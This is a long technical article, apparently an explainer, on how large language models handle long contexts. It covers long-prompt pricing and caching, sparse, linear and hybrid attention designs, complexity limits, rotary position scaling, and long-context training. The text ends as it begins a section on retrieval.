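Anthropic's *Pricing* shows how much reuse can save. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens. Suppose the novelist sends 900,000 tokens of her manuscript and asks twenty questions in an hour, one per request. Leaving out the cost of her questions and the answers, she pays $3.60 per request without caching, or $72 in total. With a one-hour cache, she pays double for the first request ($7.20) and a twentieth of the normal price for each of the other nineteen ($0.18), for a total of $10.62.

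Google's separate charge for cache storage gives some idea of what the memory is worth. In August 2026, Google charged $4.50 an hour to keep a million tokens in the cache for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $4 to process a million tokens from scratch in a long prompt. Storing the text for an hour therefore cost slightly more than processing it again.

Providers have also charged more per token for long inputs:

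| Model and date of price | Short prompt, per million input tokens | Long prompt, per million input tokens | Where the higher price starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | $10 | $20 | above 272,000 tokens |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, November 2026 | $2 | $4 | above 200,000 tokens |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, November 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | above 100,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | $4 | $4 | no surcharge |

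According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the higher rate applied to the whole request, and output also cost 1.5 times as much. The higher output price makes sense because the chips must read a larger cache for each token they write.

The surcharges seem to be disappearing from the most capable models. Anthropic used to charge extra for prompts above 200,000 tokens with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, but dropped the premium in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. For most of its recent models, it now bills a 900,000-token request at the same rate per token as a 9,000-token one. The November version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists one input price per model ($8 for GPT-6.2 Astra) and has no separate column for long prompts. This suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI has dropped its surcharge. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*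 also lists one input price for Gemini 4 Argon, $4 from December 2026, but a footnote still mentions higher rates above 200,000 tokens.

A flat price is surprising because, in a model of GPT-3's shape, each token of a 900,000-token prompt would take 7 to 12 times as many operations as each token of a 9,000-token prompt. Anthropic might be charging users with short prompts a little more to cover those with long ones, or accepting a lower margin on long requests. Its models might also use a form of attention that needs less computation. Anthropic does not publish their design, so we can tell from the price that a million-token context is commercially viable, but not what it costs to serve.

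At the 100 million tokens that Patel asked Amodei about, Llama 3.1 70B would need about 33 TB of memory for a single conversation, even with its small cache. That is the memory of more than 400 H100 chips. Going from a million tokens to 100 million would multiply the operations in a model of GPT-3's shape by about 9,000. If the price rose in proportion, reading a prompt that costs $4 at a million tokens would cost about $36,000. Cheaper chips will lower that price, but with full attention each further tenfold increase in length requires about a hundred times as much computation. The claim that a longer window only costs money is therefore convincing at a million tokens, which companies already sell at ordinary prices, but at 100 million it depends on finding a way to avoid comparing every token with every other.

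## Can cheaper forms of attention remove the limit?

Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation almost since the transformer appeared. Sparse attention compares each token with only a chosen subset of the earlier tokens. Linear attention and state-space models replace the growing key-value cache with a fixed-size block of numbers, called a state. Hybrid models use one of these methods in most layers and full attention in the rest.

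For years the substitutes made little progress. Gwern collected dozens of them and concluded in mid-2023 that each had drawbacks and that none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. He noted that the gains tended to look smaller in side-by-side comparisons of many modified transformers. Software such as FlashAttention was also extending the standard transformer's context length.

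That verdict is now out of date. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes current architectures with windows of a million tokens or more as hybrids that combine full attention with sparse or linear layers. Its examples are models with published designs, such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot tell whether their models work the same way.

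The change is partly due to demand, because models that reason at length and agents that work for hours produce and reread very long texts. The report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the computation, storage and data transfer this requires as the main obstacle to serving models more cheaply.

### Sparse attention

The simplest version is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens, say the last 128. The cache then stops growing after 128 tokens. Information can still travel further through successive layers, because a token 128 places back has already drawn on the tokens before it. Forty such layers could in theory carry information across about 5,000 tokens, less than one percent of the novelist's 753,000-token manuscript. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites earlier research showing that the reach is much shorter in practice.

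A better method is to choose the tokens by their content. DeepSeek introduced its version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in 2025 and describes it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Before the main attention runs, a small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a score:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

Here t is the current token, s is an earlier one, and j runs over the indexer's heads. Each head compares a short query with a short key, and w is that head's weight for the current token. The model then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention only to those. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention covers one token in 64.

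DeepSeek built this model from V3.1-Terminus, an existing model with full attention. It first froze that model's weights and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to match the model's existing attention pattern. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, so that it could adapt to using only the selected tokens.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts. Outside testers also found no decline on new long-context questions, and the model scored four points higher than its predecessor on one of their tests, AA-LCR. This is good evidence that most of the comparisons in full attention contribute little. The evidence that sparse attention doesn't reduce quality at all is weaker, because the sparse model had 944 billion more tokens of training on long-context data, and a full-attention model with the same extra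 training might have improved more.

Selection also doesn't make compute grow linearly with context length. The main attention now processes a fixed number of tokens for each query, but the indexer still compares each token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek has only made each comparison take much less compute.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by compressing the cache before searching it. The model alternates between two kinds of layer:

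- **Compressed sparse attention** merges the entries for every four tokens into one, using weights that the model learns. The indexer then selects 512 of the merged entries in the smaller model, V4-Flash, and 1,024 in the larger one, V4-Pro.
- **Heavily compressed attention** merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one and reads all of the merged entries.

Both kinds of attention also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. For the novelist's manuscript, a layer of compressed sparse attention in V4-Flash would search about 188,000 entries and read 512 of them, which stand for roughly 2,000 tokens. A layer of heavily compressed attention would read about 5,900 entries that cover the whole book coarsely. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per generated token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 would need.

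Long-text performance rose at the same time. On LongBench-V2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, the untuned version of V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. V4-Flash outscored V3.2 with about a third as many active parameters. DeepSeek had also added more long documents to the training data, so the new attention may not have caused the improvement, but it evidently did not prevent it.

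Based on V4-Flash's published dimensions, the indexer does about an eighth of the multiplications per entry that the main attention would do, and there are only a quarter as many entries as tokens. The search therefore takes about one thirty-second of the multiplications of full attention over the uncompressed text, and in lower precision. But because the computation grows with the square of the text's length, a 32-fold reduction allows a text only five or six times as long for the same number of multiplications.

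The successor, V4.1-Flash, shares one cache among several layers and stores most of it at about four bits per number. The part that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 GB for a million tokens, about an eightieth of what DeepSeek-V3 needs. Such a cache would take 89 GB for the 100 million tokens that Patel asked Amodei about, and two H100 chips could hold it.

The computation has shrunk too. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter, if lower-precision operations count for less. One reason is that some of the later indexers search only a shortlist, for example of 16,384 positions, selected by an earlier indexer. The earlier indexer still scans the whole text, so the computation per token still grows with length, but only slightly at these lengths. Other developers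 are refining the same idea, for instance in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026).

The main risk of sparse attention is that a token outside the selection has no direct influence in that layer. To answer a question about one forged will in a book, the model probably needs only a few passages, but to count every lie in the book it could need thousands, more than it can select at once. The model makes a new selection for each token it writes and in several layers, so it may cover many passages over a long answer, but it can still miss a passage that has a low index score when it is needed.

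### A state of fixed size

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose a model skips the softmax step and simply weights each value v by the product of the current query q with the matching key k. The result is

(q · k₁)v₁ + (q · k₂)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so the program can keep it as a running total W, a square table of numbers, and add each new token's contribution to it. The program then no longer needs that token's key or value. Each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text already is. Katharopoulos and colleagues developed this idea in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). They also transform the queries and keys, which partly makes up for the missing softmax.

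A plain running total has an obvious weakness. Suppose the manuscript says in chapter 3 that the trial will be in March and in chapter 9 that the judge has moved it to May. The total would contain both dates, and a query about the trial would return a mixture. Newer designs therefore correct the state as they go, using what researchers call the delta rule. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the version in Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In slightly simplified notation it is

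W_new = W D + β (v − W D k) kᵀ

The factor D lets old contents fade. W D k is what the state currently returns for the key k, here "March". The bracket is the difference between "March" and the new value, "May", and β sets how much of that difference to write. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the new state returns exactly "May". For keys at right angles to k, only the fading changes what the state returns.

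An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, uses one fading rate for a whole attention head. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate rate for each feature of the keys, so some information can last while the rest fades quickly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from one of Moonshot's competitors, reports that in experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

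State-space models reach a similar result from control engineering. They update a state h with each input x and read an output y from it:

h_new = A h + B x,  y = C h_new

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023. Its state update depends on the current token, so the model can learn to store a name and ignore a filler word. Later versions of Mamba are mathematically close to linear attention.

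The memory saving is very large on long texts. A linear-attention layer with 32 heads, each with a state of 128 by 128 numbers, stores 524,288 numbers. One layer of Llama 3.1 70B's cache reaches that size after 256 tokens and is about 3,900 times as large at a million tokens. Short texts benefit less. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier studies in which linear attention became faster than full attention only from about 8,000 tokens.

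### What a fixed state cannot hold

A state of fixed size cannot preserve every possible text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this in *Repeat After Me* (2024) with a counting argument. Suppose the state has b bits, so that it can take at most 2^b different values. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible texts of n tokens. When the model has finished reading and has to repeat the text, its output depends only on the state. If two texts leave the same state, the model gives the same output for both and is wrong about at least one. It can therefore repeat at most 2^b texts correctly, and for a random text

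P(correct) ≤ 2^b / V^n

To be right at least half the time, the model needs b ≥ n · log₂V − 1. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits per token. No training method or amount of data can overcome this bound, which is why some people call the limit fundamental.

The theorem still leaves room for long texts. Thirty layers of the size described above, with 2 bytes per number, would hold about 250 million bits. By this count, that is enough for 15 million random tokens, or about twenty manuscripts as long as the novelist's. Real prose would take less space because it is far more predictable than random tokens.

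Actual models run into trouble much earlier than the bound implies, because having enough bits doesn't mean a model can use them. One reason is that a head whose keys have 128 numbers can return exact, unrelated values for at most 128 keys, since any further key is a linear combination of the others. Jelassi and colleagues tested trained models by giving them a phone book and asking for one person's number. When the phone book was long enough, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The size of that gap is probably out of date, because Mamba has had successors since then and the delta rule is partly an attempt to improve this kind of recall.

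The order of reading also matters. The novelist asks about the forged will after the model has read the book. A transformer can then look back at every token in its cache, but a model with a fixed-size state must already have kept the relevant remarks. Arora and colleagues found in *Just read twice* (2024) that recurrent models did better when the prompt contained the text twice, which fits this explanation because the state already holds the question or the kind of task when the second reading begins.

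### Hybrids

A hybrid model avoids the recall limit by keeping full attention in a few layers. Those layers store keys and values for every token, so the exact wording remains available. The other layers, which make up most of the model, use a fixed amount of computation per token.

The cleanest comparison comes from *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which Moonshot used three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. The model had 48 billion parameters and used 3 billion per token. According to the abstract, it beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe on every task evaluated. It also cut the cache by up to 75 percent, as expected when three in four layers need none, and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

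Other developers chose different ratios and different cheap layers:

| Model | Cheaper layers per full-attention layer | Saving its developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 3, Kimi Delta Attention | cache up to 75 percent smaller |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba, 2025) | 3, Gated DeltaNet | over 10 times the throughput of Qwen3-32B above 32,000 tokens |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi, 2025) | 5, sliding windows of 128 tokens | cache nearly 6 times smaller |
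| Nemotron-H 8B (Nvidia, 2025) | 6, Mamba-2 | models in the series up to 3 times as fast as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of similar size |

The speed figures are hard to compare. Qwen3-Next uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion, so much of that tenfold gain doesn't come from changes to attention. Nvidia reported that Nemotron-H was at least about as accurate as the models it was compared with, but those models also differed in their training data.

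Moonshot has since used the design at a much larger scale. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model built on Kimi Delta Attention, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a window of a million tokens. The ratio is again three to one, according to arxiviq's summary in *Kimi K3*. This removes one common doubt about Gwern's list, that a variant might work in small experiments but fail in a large model. There is less evidence about how K3 uses a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Moonshot published benchmark scores at that length but no measurements of where the model's attention goes.

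Hybrids need less computation for a long context, but the computation still eventually grows quadratically with length. If a quarter of the layers keep full attention, the quadratic part falls to a quarter, so the same amount of computation can process a text twice as long. Some newer designs replace full attention with sliding windows, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* notes that their memory use stays constant at any length. But the counting argument applies to them in full, because every layer has a fixed amount of storage.

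### Why MiniMax went back

The Chinese company MiniMax moved in the opposite direction. Its MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, had seven layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention and accepted up to 4 million tokens. In October 2025 the company released M2, which used full attention in every layer, and published an unusually frank explanation of the change.

The main reason was quality. The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, including a long-context one, but at a larger scale MiniMax found clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. It developed better tests for this but could not be sure they would still predict the results of larger models. Harder tests also needed much more computation to produce a clear result. MiniMax also tried converting a full-attention model to a mix of full and sliding-window attention, but performance fell noticeably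 on long inputs. The company suspected that the model had formed its long-range attention patterns early in training and could not easily rebuild them.

MiniMax's other reasons were practical. It found that linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors in the stored state and worked poorly with software for prompt caching and faster generation, which had been designed for the ordinary cache. Problems like these can cancel the advantage of a method that needs less computation in theory. MiniMax still expected efficient attention to become worthwhile as contexts grew faster than computing power.

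Kimi Linear appeared within days of M2 and reached the opposite conclusion. Both conclusions can be true, because MiniMax had used an older kind of linear attention and seven linear layers for every full-attention layer, while Moonshot used three. DeepSeek's conversion to sparse attention also succeeded where MiniMax's conversion to sliding windows failed. DeepSeek's model can select tokens from anywhere in the text, and it was trained on nearly a trillion more tokens to adapt to the change. But MiniMax's experience is a good reason to be wary of claims that a more efficient design matches full attention when the only evidence is standard benchmarks run by the developer.

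### Does attention have to be quadratic?

None of these designs computes full attention faster. They compute something else that seems to serve as well. Theory suggests that this is unavoidable.

Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that no algorithm can compute attention, even approximately, in substantially less than quadratic time unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no general method for checking whether a logical formula can be true is much faster than trying every combination of true and false. Nobody has proved it, but many results in computer science assume it, and most researchers would be surprised if it were false.

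A search problem connects the two. Given n lists of zeros and ones, the problem is to determine whether any two never have a one in the same place. If the hypothesis is true, no method is much faster than checking all the pairs, unless the lists are very short. The lists can be turned into queries and keys so that such a pair would get a very high attention score, and the output of attention would show whether one exists. A much faster way to compute attention would therefore also be a much faster way to search the pairs.

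*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that the difficulty depends on the size of the entries in the queries and keys. When each query and key has a number of entries proportional to log n, and those entries stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention very closely in almost linear time. If the entries reach that size, no algorithm can do much better than quadratic time in the worst case, under the same hypothesis. Small entries give all the tokens fairly similar weights, so the fast approximation works when attention is diffuse. Larger entries let a single token stand out, which the novelist needs when attention has to pick out one remark in a long book, and approximating attention can then take close to quadratic time.

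These theorems concern the computation of attention, but some tasks impose a similar limit on any architecture. Alman and Yu showed in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a large set of documents, and that no substantially subquadratic method can do so in general, again under a standard assumption. A fixed-state model that reads the set once will therefore fail on some inputs, regardless of its training. So will any conventional program that runs equally fast, because the difficulty comes from the task itself.

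The theorems show that computation must grow quadratically with length in the worst case, but they do not set a length beyond which a model stops working. Natural text, unlike the worst case, may contain regularities that make the important tokens easier to find, and DeepSeek's results suggest that a crude search finds most of them.

Few tasks require comparing every pair of tokens anyway. To copy-edit a chapter, a model needs the nearby sentences, the novelist's preferences and some facts from earlier chapters. Answering her question about the forged will takes one search through the book, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the book's length. Checking the whole manuscript for contradictions comes closer to requiring every comparison, since any statement might conflict with any other. Even then, an editor would group the statements by character or event and compare them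 within each group.

The theorems are consistent with the engineering view at the context lengths now available, where more efficient attention has greatly reduced computation with little measured loss. They matter more at 100 million tokens, where an indexer that scans the whole text would make 10,000 times as many comparisons as at a million. A model with only fixed-size states would avoid those comparisons but would have to discard some of what it read.

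## How are models trained to read longer texts?

A model can fail on a long text even when the computer running it has enough memory. LLaMA, which Meta released in early 2023, was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested its 7-billion-parameter version on longer passages from books and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. A perplexity of 7 means the model does about as well as someone guessing among seven equally likely tokens. LLaMA's perplexity was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096, about the same as an untrained model's.

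LLaMA fails on the longer text because of how it keeps track of positions. A model in this state cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer is in a passage at position 2,900. If LLaMA had only ignored the first half of the text, its perplexity would have stayed near 7.

### Rotary position encoding

The attention formula compares tokens by their content and takes little account of their order. Most current models add the order with rotary position encoding. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position m, pair j turns by m · θⱼ, where

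θⱼ = b^(−2j/d)

Here d is the length of the key, j counts the pairs from 0, and b is a constant, originally 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. Apart from the usual division by √d, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n becomes

score(m, n) = Σⱼ |qⱼ| |kⱼ| cos((m − n)θⱼ + φⱼ)

where |qⱼ| and |kⱼ| are the lengths of the two arrows and φⱼ is the angle between them before they turn. Only the distance m − n matters, so a phrase works the same way on page 1 and page 300.

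Suppose a key has just four numbers, which form two pairs with θ equal to 1 and 0.01. If all the arrows have length 1 and start in the same direction, a token 10 places back contributes cos 10 = −0.84 through the first pair and cos 0.1 = 0.995 through the second. At 11 places back, the contributions are 0.004 and 0.994. Moving the token by one place changes the fast pair's contribution a lot but hardly changes the slow pair's, which makes the slow pair useful for matching tokens by content over long distances.

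The slowest-rotating pair of numbers in LLaMA's 128-number keys takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. Within 2,048 tokens it turns by less than 14 degrees, so training never included a larger angle for that pair. At 4,096 tokens the angle reaches 27 degrees. Chen and colleagues attribute the damage at longer distances to the attention score being a sum of many cosines. Such a sum can follow almost any curve, so good behaviour up to 2,048 tokens doesn't guarantee good behaviour beyond that. They fitted one to random points so that it stayed roughly between −1 and 1 over the trained range, and found that it could exceed 8,000 outside it. If a distant token gets such a large score, softmax gives it nearly all the weight and leaves almost none for the passage 100 tokens back.

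### Rescaling the positions

The obvious remedy is more training on longer texts, but LLaMA adapted very slowly. After more than 10,000 batches, Chen and colleagues found that its usable window had grown only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. They had much more success with position interpolation, which squeezes the new positions into the old range:

new position = m · L / L′

where L is the trained length and L′ the longer one. To extend LLaMA from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, the program treats token 8,000 as if it stood at position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. This alone brought the perplexity at 8,192 tokens below 20. After 1,000 steps of further training, a version extended to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 6.8 at full length, better than the original model's at 2,048. It did slightly worse on some short tasks, probably because squeezing makes neighbouring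 tokens harder to tell apart.

In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) avoided some of that loss by rescaling each pair according to how many full turns it makes within the trained length. For LLaMA models, they recommend leaving a pair unchanged if it makes more than 32 turns, because all its angles have already occurred many times in training. The method slows a pair that makes less than one turn by the full factor L′/L, and slows the pairs in between by less. For a sixteenfold extension, it also multiplies all the attention scores by about 1.6 before softmax, which gives the largest ones more weight.

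With YaRN, Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 from 4,096 tokens to 65,536 using only about 1.7 billion tokens of training. The 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 2.4 at 65,536 tokens but broke down at 131,072, where its perplexity rose above 10. They doubled the rescaling factor and trained for another 200 steps on texts of the same length. This version had a perplexity of 2.4 at 131,072 tokens, twice the length of the texts in its extra training.

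Perplexity can be misleading here, though. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared YaRN, applied without training on long texts, with cutting the text down to the trained length. The two gave nearly the same perplexity, and both failed to retrieve a fact from far back in the text. Most tokens are easy to predict from the last few pages, so a model can predict a long text well without using its beginning. Gelberg and colleagues trace YaRN's failure to the slow pairs. The model relies on them to match content, and the rescaling changes their angles most at long distances.

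### Newer ways to handle position

Developers now commonly raise the constant b before training on long texts. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers raised it from 10,000 to a million. In a key of 128 numbers, the slowest pair then takes about 5 million tokens to make a full turn, up from about 54,000. They found that raising b gave better retrieval from long texts than interpolation alone. Other developers combine the two methods.

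*AdaRoPE* (2026) sets the turning speeds and the sharpening through training instead of by formula. Its experiments extended the context of two small models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. With the rest of the model frozen, training on as few as 100 samples gave significantly better results on long-context tasks than YaRN.

Gelberg and colleagues removed the position encoding altogether. A transformer can learn something about order without it, because each token attends only to earlier ones, but models trained without it from the start learn more slowly. They therefore trained with rotary encoding, dropped it near the end, and let the model adapt briefly at its original context length. The resulting models, of up to 7 billion parameters, could retrieve facts from texts well beyond that length and did as well as before on short ones. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) offers some independent support. Its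 developers gave a hybrid model 100 billion tokens of long-context training, once with YaRN and once without position encoding. Both versions did well, but the one without encoding was clearly better at the longest lengths. A pure transformer of that size might not benefit as much, because a hybrid's recurrent layers process the tokens in order anyway.

In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) give a theoretical reason to think that rotary encoding has a limit, because it has to do two things at once. A query about a country should score "France" above "chair" wherever the two words appear, which requires pairs of dimensions that barely rotate with distance. The model should also detect when a token moves by one place, which requires pairs that rotate quickly. In a typical setup, the fastest pair makes over 5,215 turns in 32,768 tokens and the slowest makes about a hundredth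 of one. As the text grows, more of the pairs complete many turns, and their contributions start to look like noise. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given preference between two keys must either reverse too often or become almost insensitive to one-token shifts.

The theorem counts against the claim that training at the right length solves every problem, but it covers only one comparison in one attention head. A large model has thousands of heads that can divide the two jobs, so the theorem doesn't set a maximum window for the whole model. Wu and colleagues also improved existing models without further training by changing the strength of the fast pairs. Their best gains were 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gains that large suggest part of what people call degradation comes from a component developers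 can adjust or replace.

### The usual training recipe

Developers still do most of the training on short texts, because long ones take more computation per token. They lengthen the texts in stages near the end. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a 2026 report from the Russian company Yandex, documents the whole sequence for one model:

| Stage | Length of training texts | Tokens in the stage |
|---|---|---|
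| General pretraining | 8,192 | 17.5 trillion |
| First extension | 32,768 | 50 billion |
| Second extension | 262,144 | 240 billion |
| Reasoning and agent data | 131,072 | 280 billion |

The two extensions account for 1.6 percent of all the tokens. The second is equivalent to about 900,000 full-length training sequences, compared with more than 2 billion sequences in general pretraining. Yandex found that more training at 32,768 tokens did little to improve its long-context test results, so it used most of the extension tokens at 262,144. The A.X K2 developers instead used about 220 billion tokens at 32,000 before moving to 128,000.

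Training on long texts can damage a model's other skills. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes extending a model's context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in two steps. The first used scientific papers, long web pages and synthetic tasks, and the second changed the mixture to recover abilities in mathematics, code and reasoning that can decline during the first. The Swiss report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent the damage from the start. The extension took four steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens each. In every step, most of the tokens came from the ordinary training mixture, and the rest came from long documents and synthetic long tasks.

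The last stage of training is usually reinforcement learning on long agent runs. The model works through a task over many steps, for example reading files and running tests to repair a program. A checker scores the outcome, and the training makes the steps of successful runs more likely. By step 200, the context contains many of the model's own earlier decisions, and what it should do next often depends on them. The research organisation Epoch AI credits reinforcement learning with a significant improvement in how current models use their contexts. It also points out that if a run takes weeks, researchers have to wait weeks to find out whether a new method works.

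Yandex prepared its model for this stage by including records of tool use in the last part of pretraining, which improved the results of later reinforcement learning. It cut the context length back to 131,072 tokens there because good examples of longer reasoning were rare and the longest agent runs contained more noise and redundant steps.

### The shortage of suitable texts

Books and other documents of several hundred thousand tokens are scarce. *SpectralShift* (2026) used mainly 64,000-token training because its dataset had too few sequences longer than 128,000 tokens. Many long texts are also of little use. In a year of server logs, for example, almost nothing on the last page depends on the first. The novelist's manuscript is better material because a remark about the will in chapter 2 changes the meaning of a scene at the trial. But next-token prediction teaches the model little about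 that connection, because knowing about the remark makes only a few of the manuscript's 753,000 tokens much easier to predict.

Training can simulate long distances between parts of a text, but this solves only part of the problem. In *PoSE*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) cut several short chunks from a long document and numbered them as if they stood far apart. Short training texts can then cover all the positions of a long one. The model gets used to large distances, but it never has to find a remark among hundreds of pages of other text.

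Developers therefore create synthetic long tasks. For Apertus 1.5, they inserted questions and answers into long documents. Yandex used questions that require information from all over a book, questions about large spreadsheets, and collections of legal or medical documents full of similar terms. Its model's scores on standard long-context tests rose, but the model came to rely too much on the documents it received. When Yandex added irrelevant documents to factual questions, scores fell by 30 to 40 percent compared with the same questions alone. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10 percent.

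### How fast windows have grown

Advertised windows have grown about a thousandfold since GPT-2. Sandlund gives GPT-2's window as 1,024 tokens and says the limit doubled with each generation up to GPT-4. That implies 4,096 tokens for the first ChatGPT, half the figure Understanding AI gives. The table shows some of the main steps.

| Model | Released | Advertised window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
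| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 1,024 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 8,192 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | about 100,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2023 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 1 million |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 10 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 200,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 1 million |
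| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 1 million |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 1 million |

Epoch AI estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. This seems to conflict with Patel's remark that they had stayed in the same range since GPT-4 Turbo, but both statements depend heavily on which models one counts. Context lengths grew about 30-fold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, but about 11-fold a year if the second model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. From GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Fable 5.1, they only about doubled each year.

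Patel's remark fits Claude Opus 4.5, whose window was barely larger than GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier. It doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the longer prompts that Anthropic accepted for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. But he was more accurate than anyone who extrapolated the 30-fold rate. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo, that rate would have produced windows of about 115 million tokens by late 2025 and more than 3 billion by late 2026, but the leading companies have settled at about a million.

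Cost is at least part of the reason advertised context windows are not longer. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window and chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run. However, Epoch AI also notes that models can become incoherent well before their windows are full, and a company has little reason to pay for a longer window if its model uses its current one poorly.

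### Trained length and served length

Amodei suggested to Patel that such degradation may come from serving a model with a longer context than it was trained on. He said a company might still offer the longer window because it is better than nothing. He also allowed that training at long lengths might be harder.

The experiments with LLaMA and YaRN show that exceeding the range a model has adapted to can suddenly ruin its predictions. Users of current models mostly describe a gradual decline instead. That could still result from training, because a model may have seen very little text at its longest trained length. Yandex's figures show how small that amount can be.

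The nominal length can also overstate how much long text a model was trained on. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, and Apertus 1.5's developers blocked attention between those documents. A short article then gives the model no training in using distant text, even if the sequence is 131,072 tokens long.

Llama 4 Scout is a good test case because its advertised window is about 40 times the length it was trained on. Meta advertised 10 million tokens but said at the launch that it had trained the model at 256,000. Better-documented extensions are much smaller. Peng and colleagues extended their models to twice the length of the training texts. The A.X K2 developers also doubled their model's length, from 128,000 tokens to 256,000, and reported good results at finding single facts.

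If Scout does badly on a codebase of 2 million tokens, Amodei's explanation applies directly, and the failure counts against Meta's advertising more than against scaling. If it also does much worse at 200,000 tokens than at 10,000, the gap between trained and served length cannot explain that drop. The cause could be too little training at that length, a weakness in the position encoding, or a more general difficulty with long inputs. This comparison is harder to make for the models Patel asked about, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advertise the lengths they serve but generally do not publish the lengths they train at.

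## What is done when the text still does not fit?

When a text is longer than the context window, the harness has to show the model one part of it at a time. The usual methods differ in how they choose that part and how much of the rest they keep.

Suppose a company wants to audit its web application for places where text typed by a user reaches the database unchecked, which attackers can use to read or delete data. The application has 200,000 lines of code, or about 4 million tokens, four times the context window of today's leading models. The audit is hard to divide because the user's text may enter in one file, pass through a second and reach the database in a third.

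### Retrieval

In retrieval, a program cuts the text into passages, scores each one against a query and puts the highest-scoring passages into the context window. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Embedding search converts the passage and the query into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, so it can match "fond of watermelon" to "enjoys fruit".

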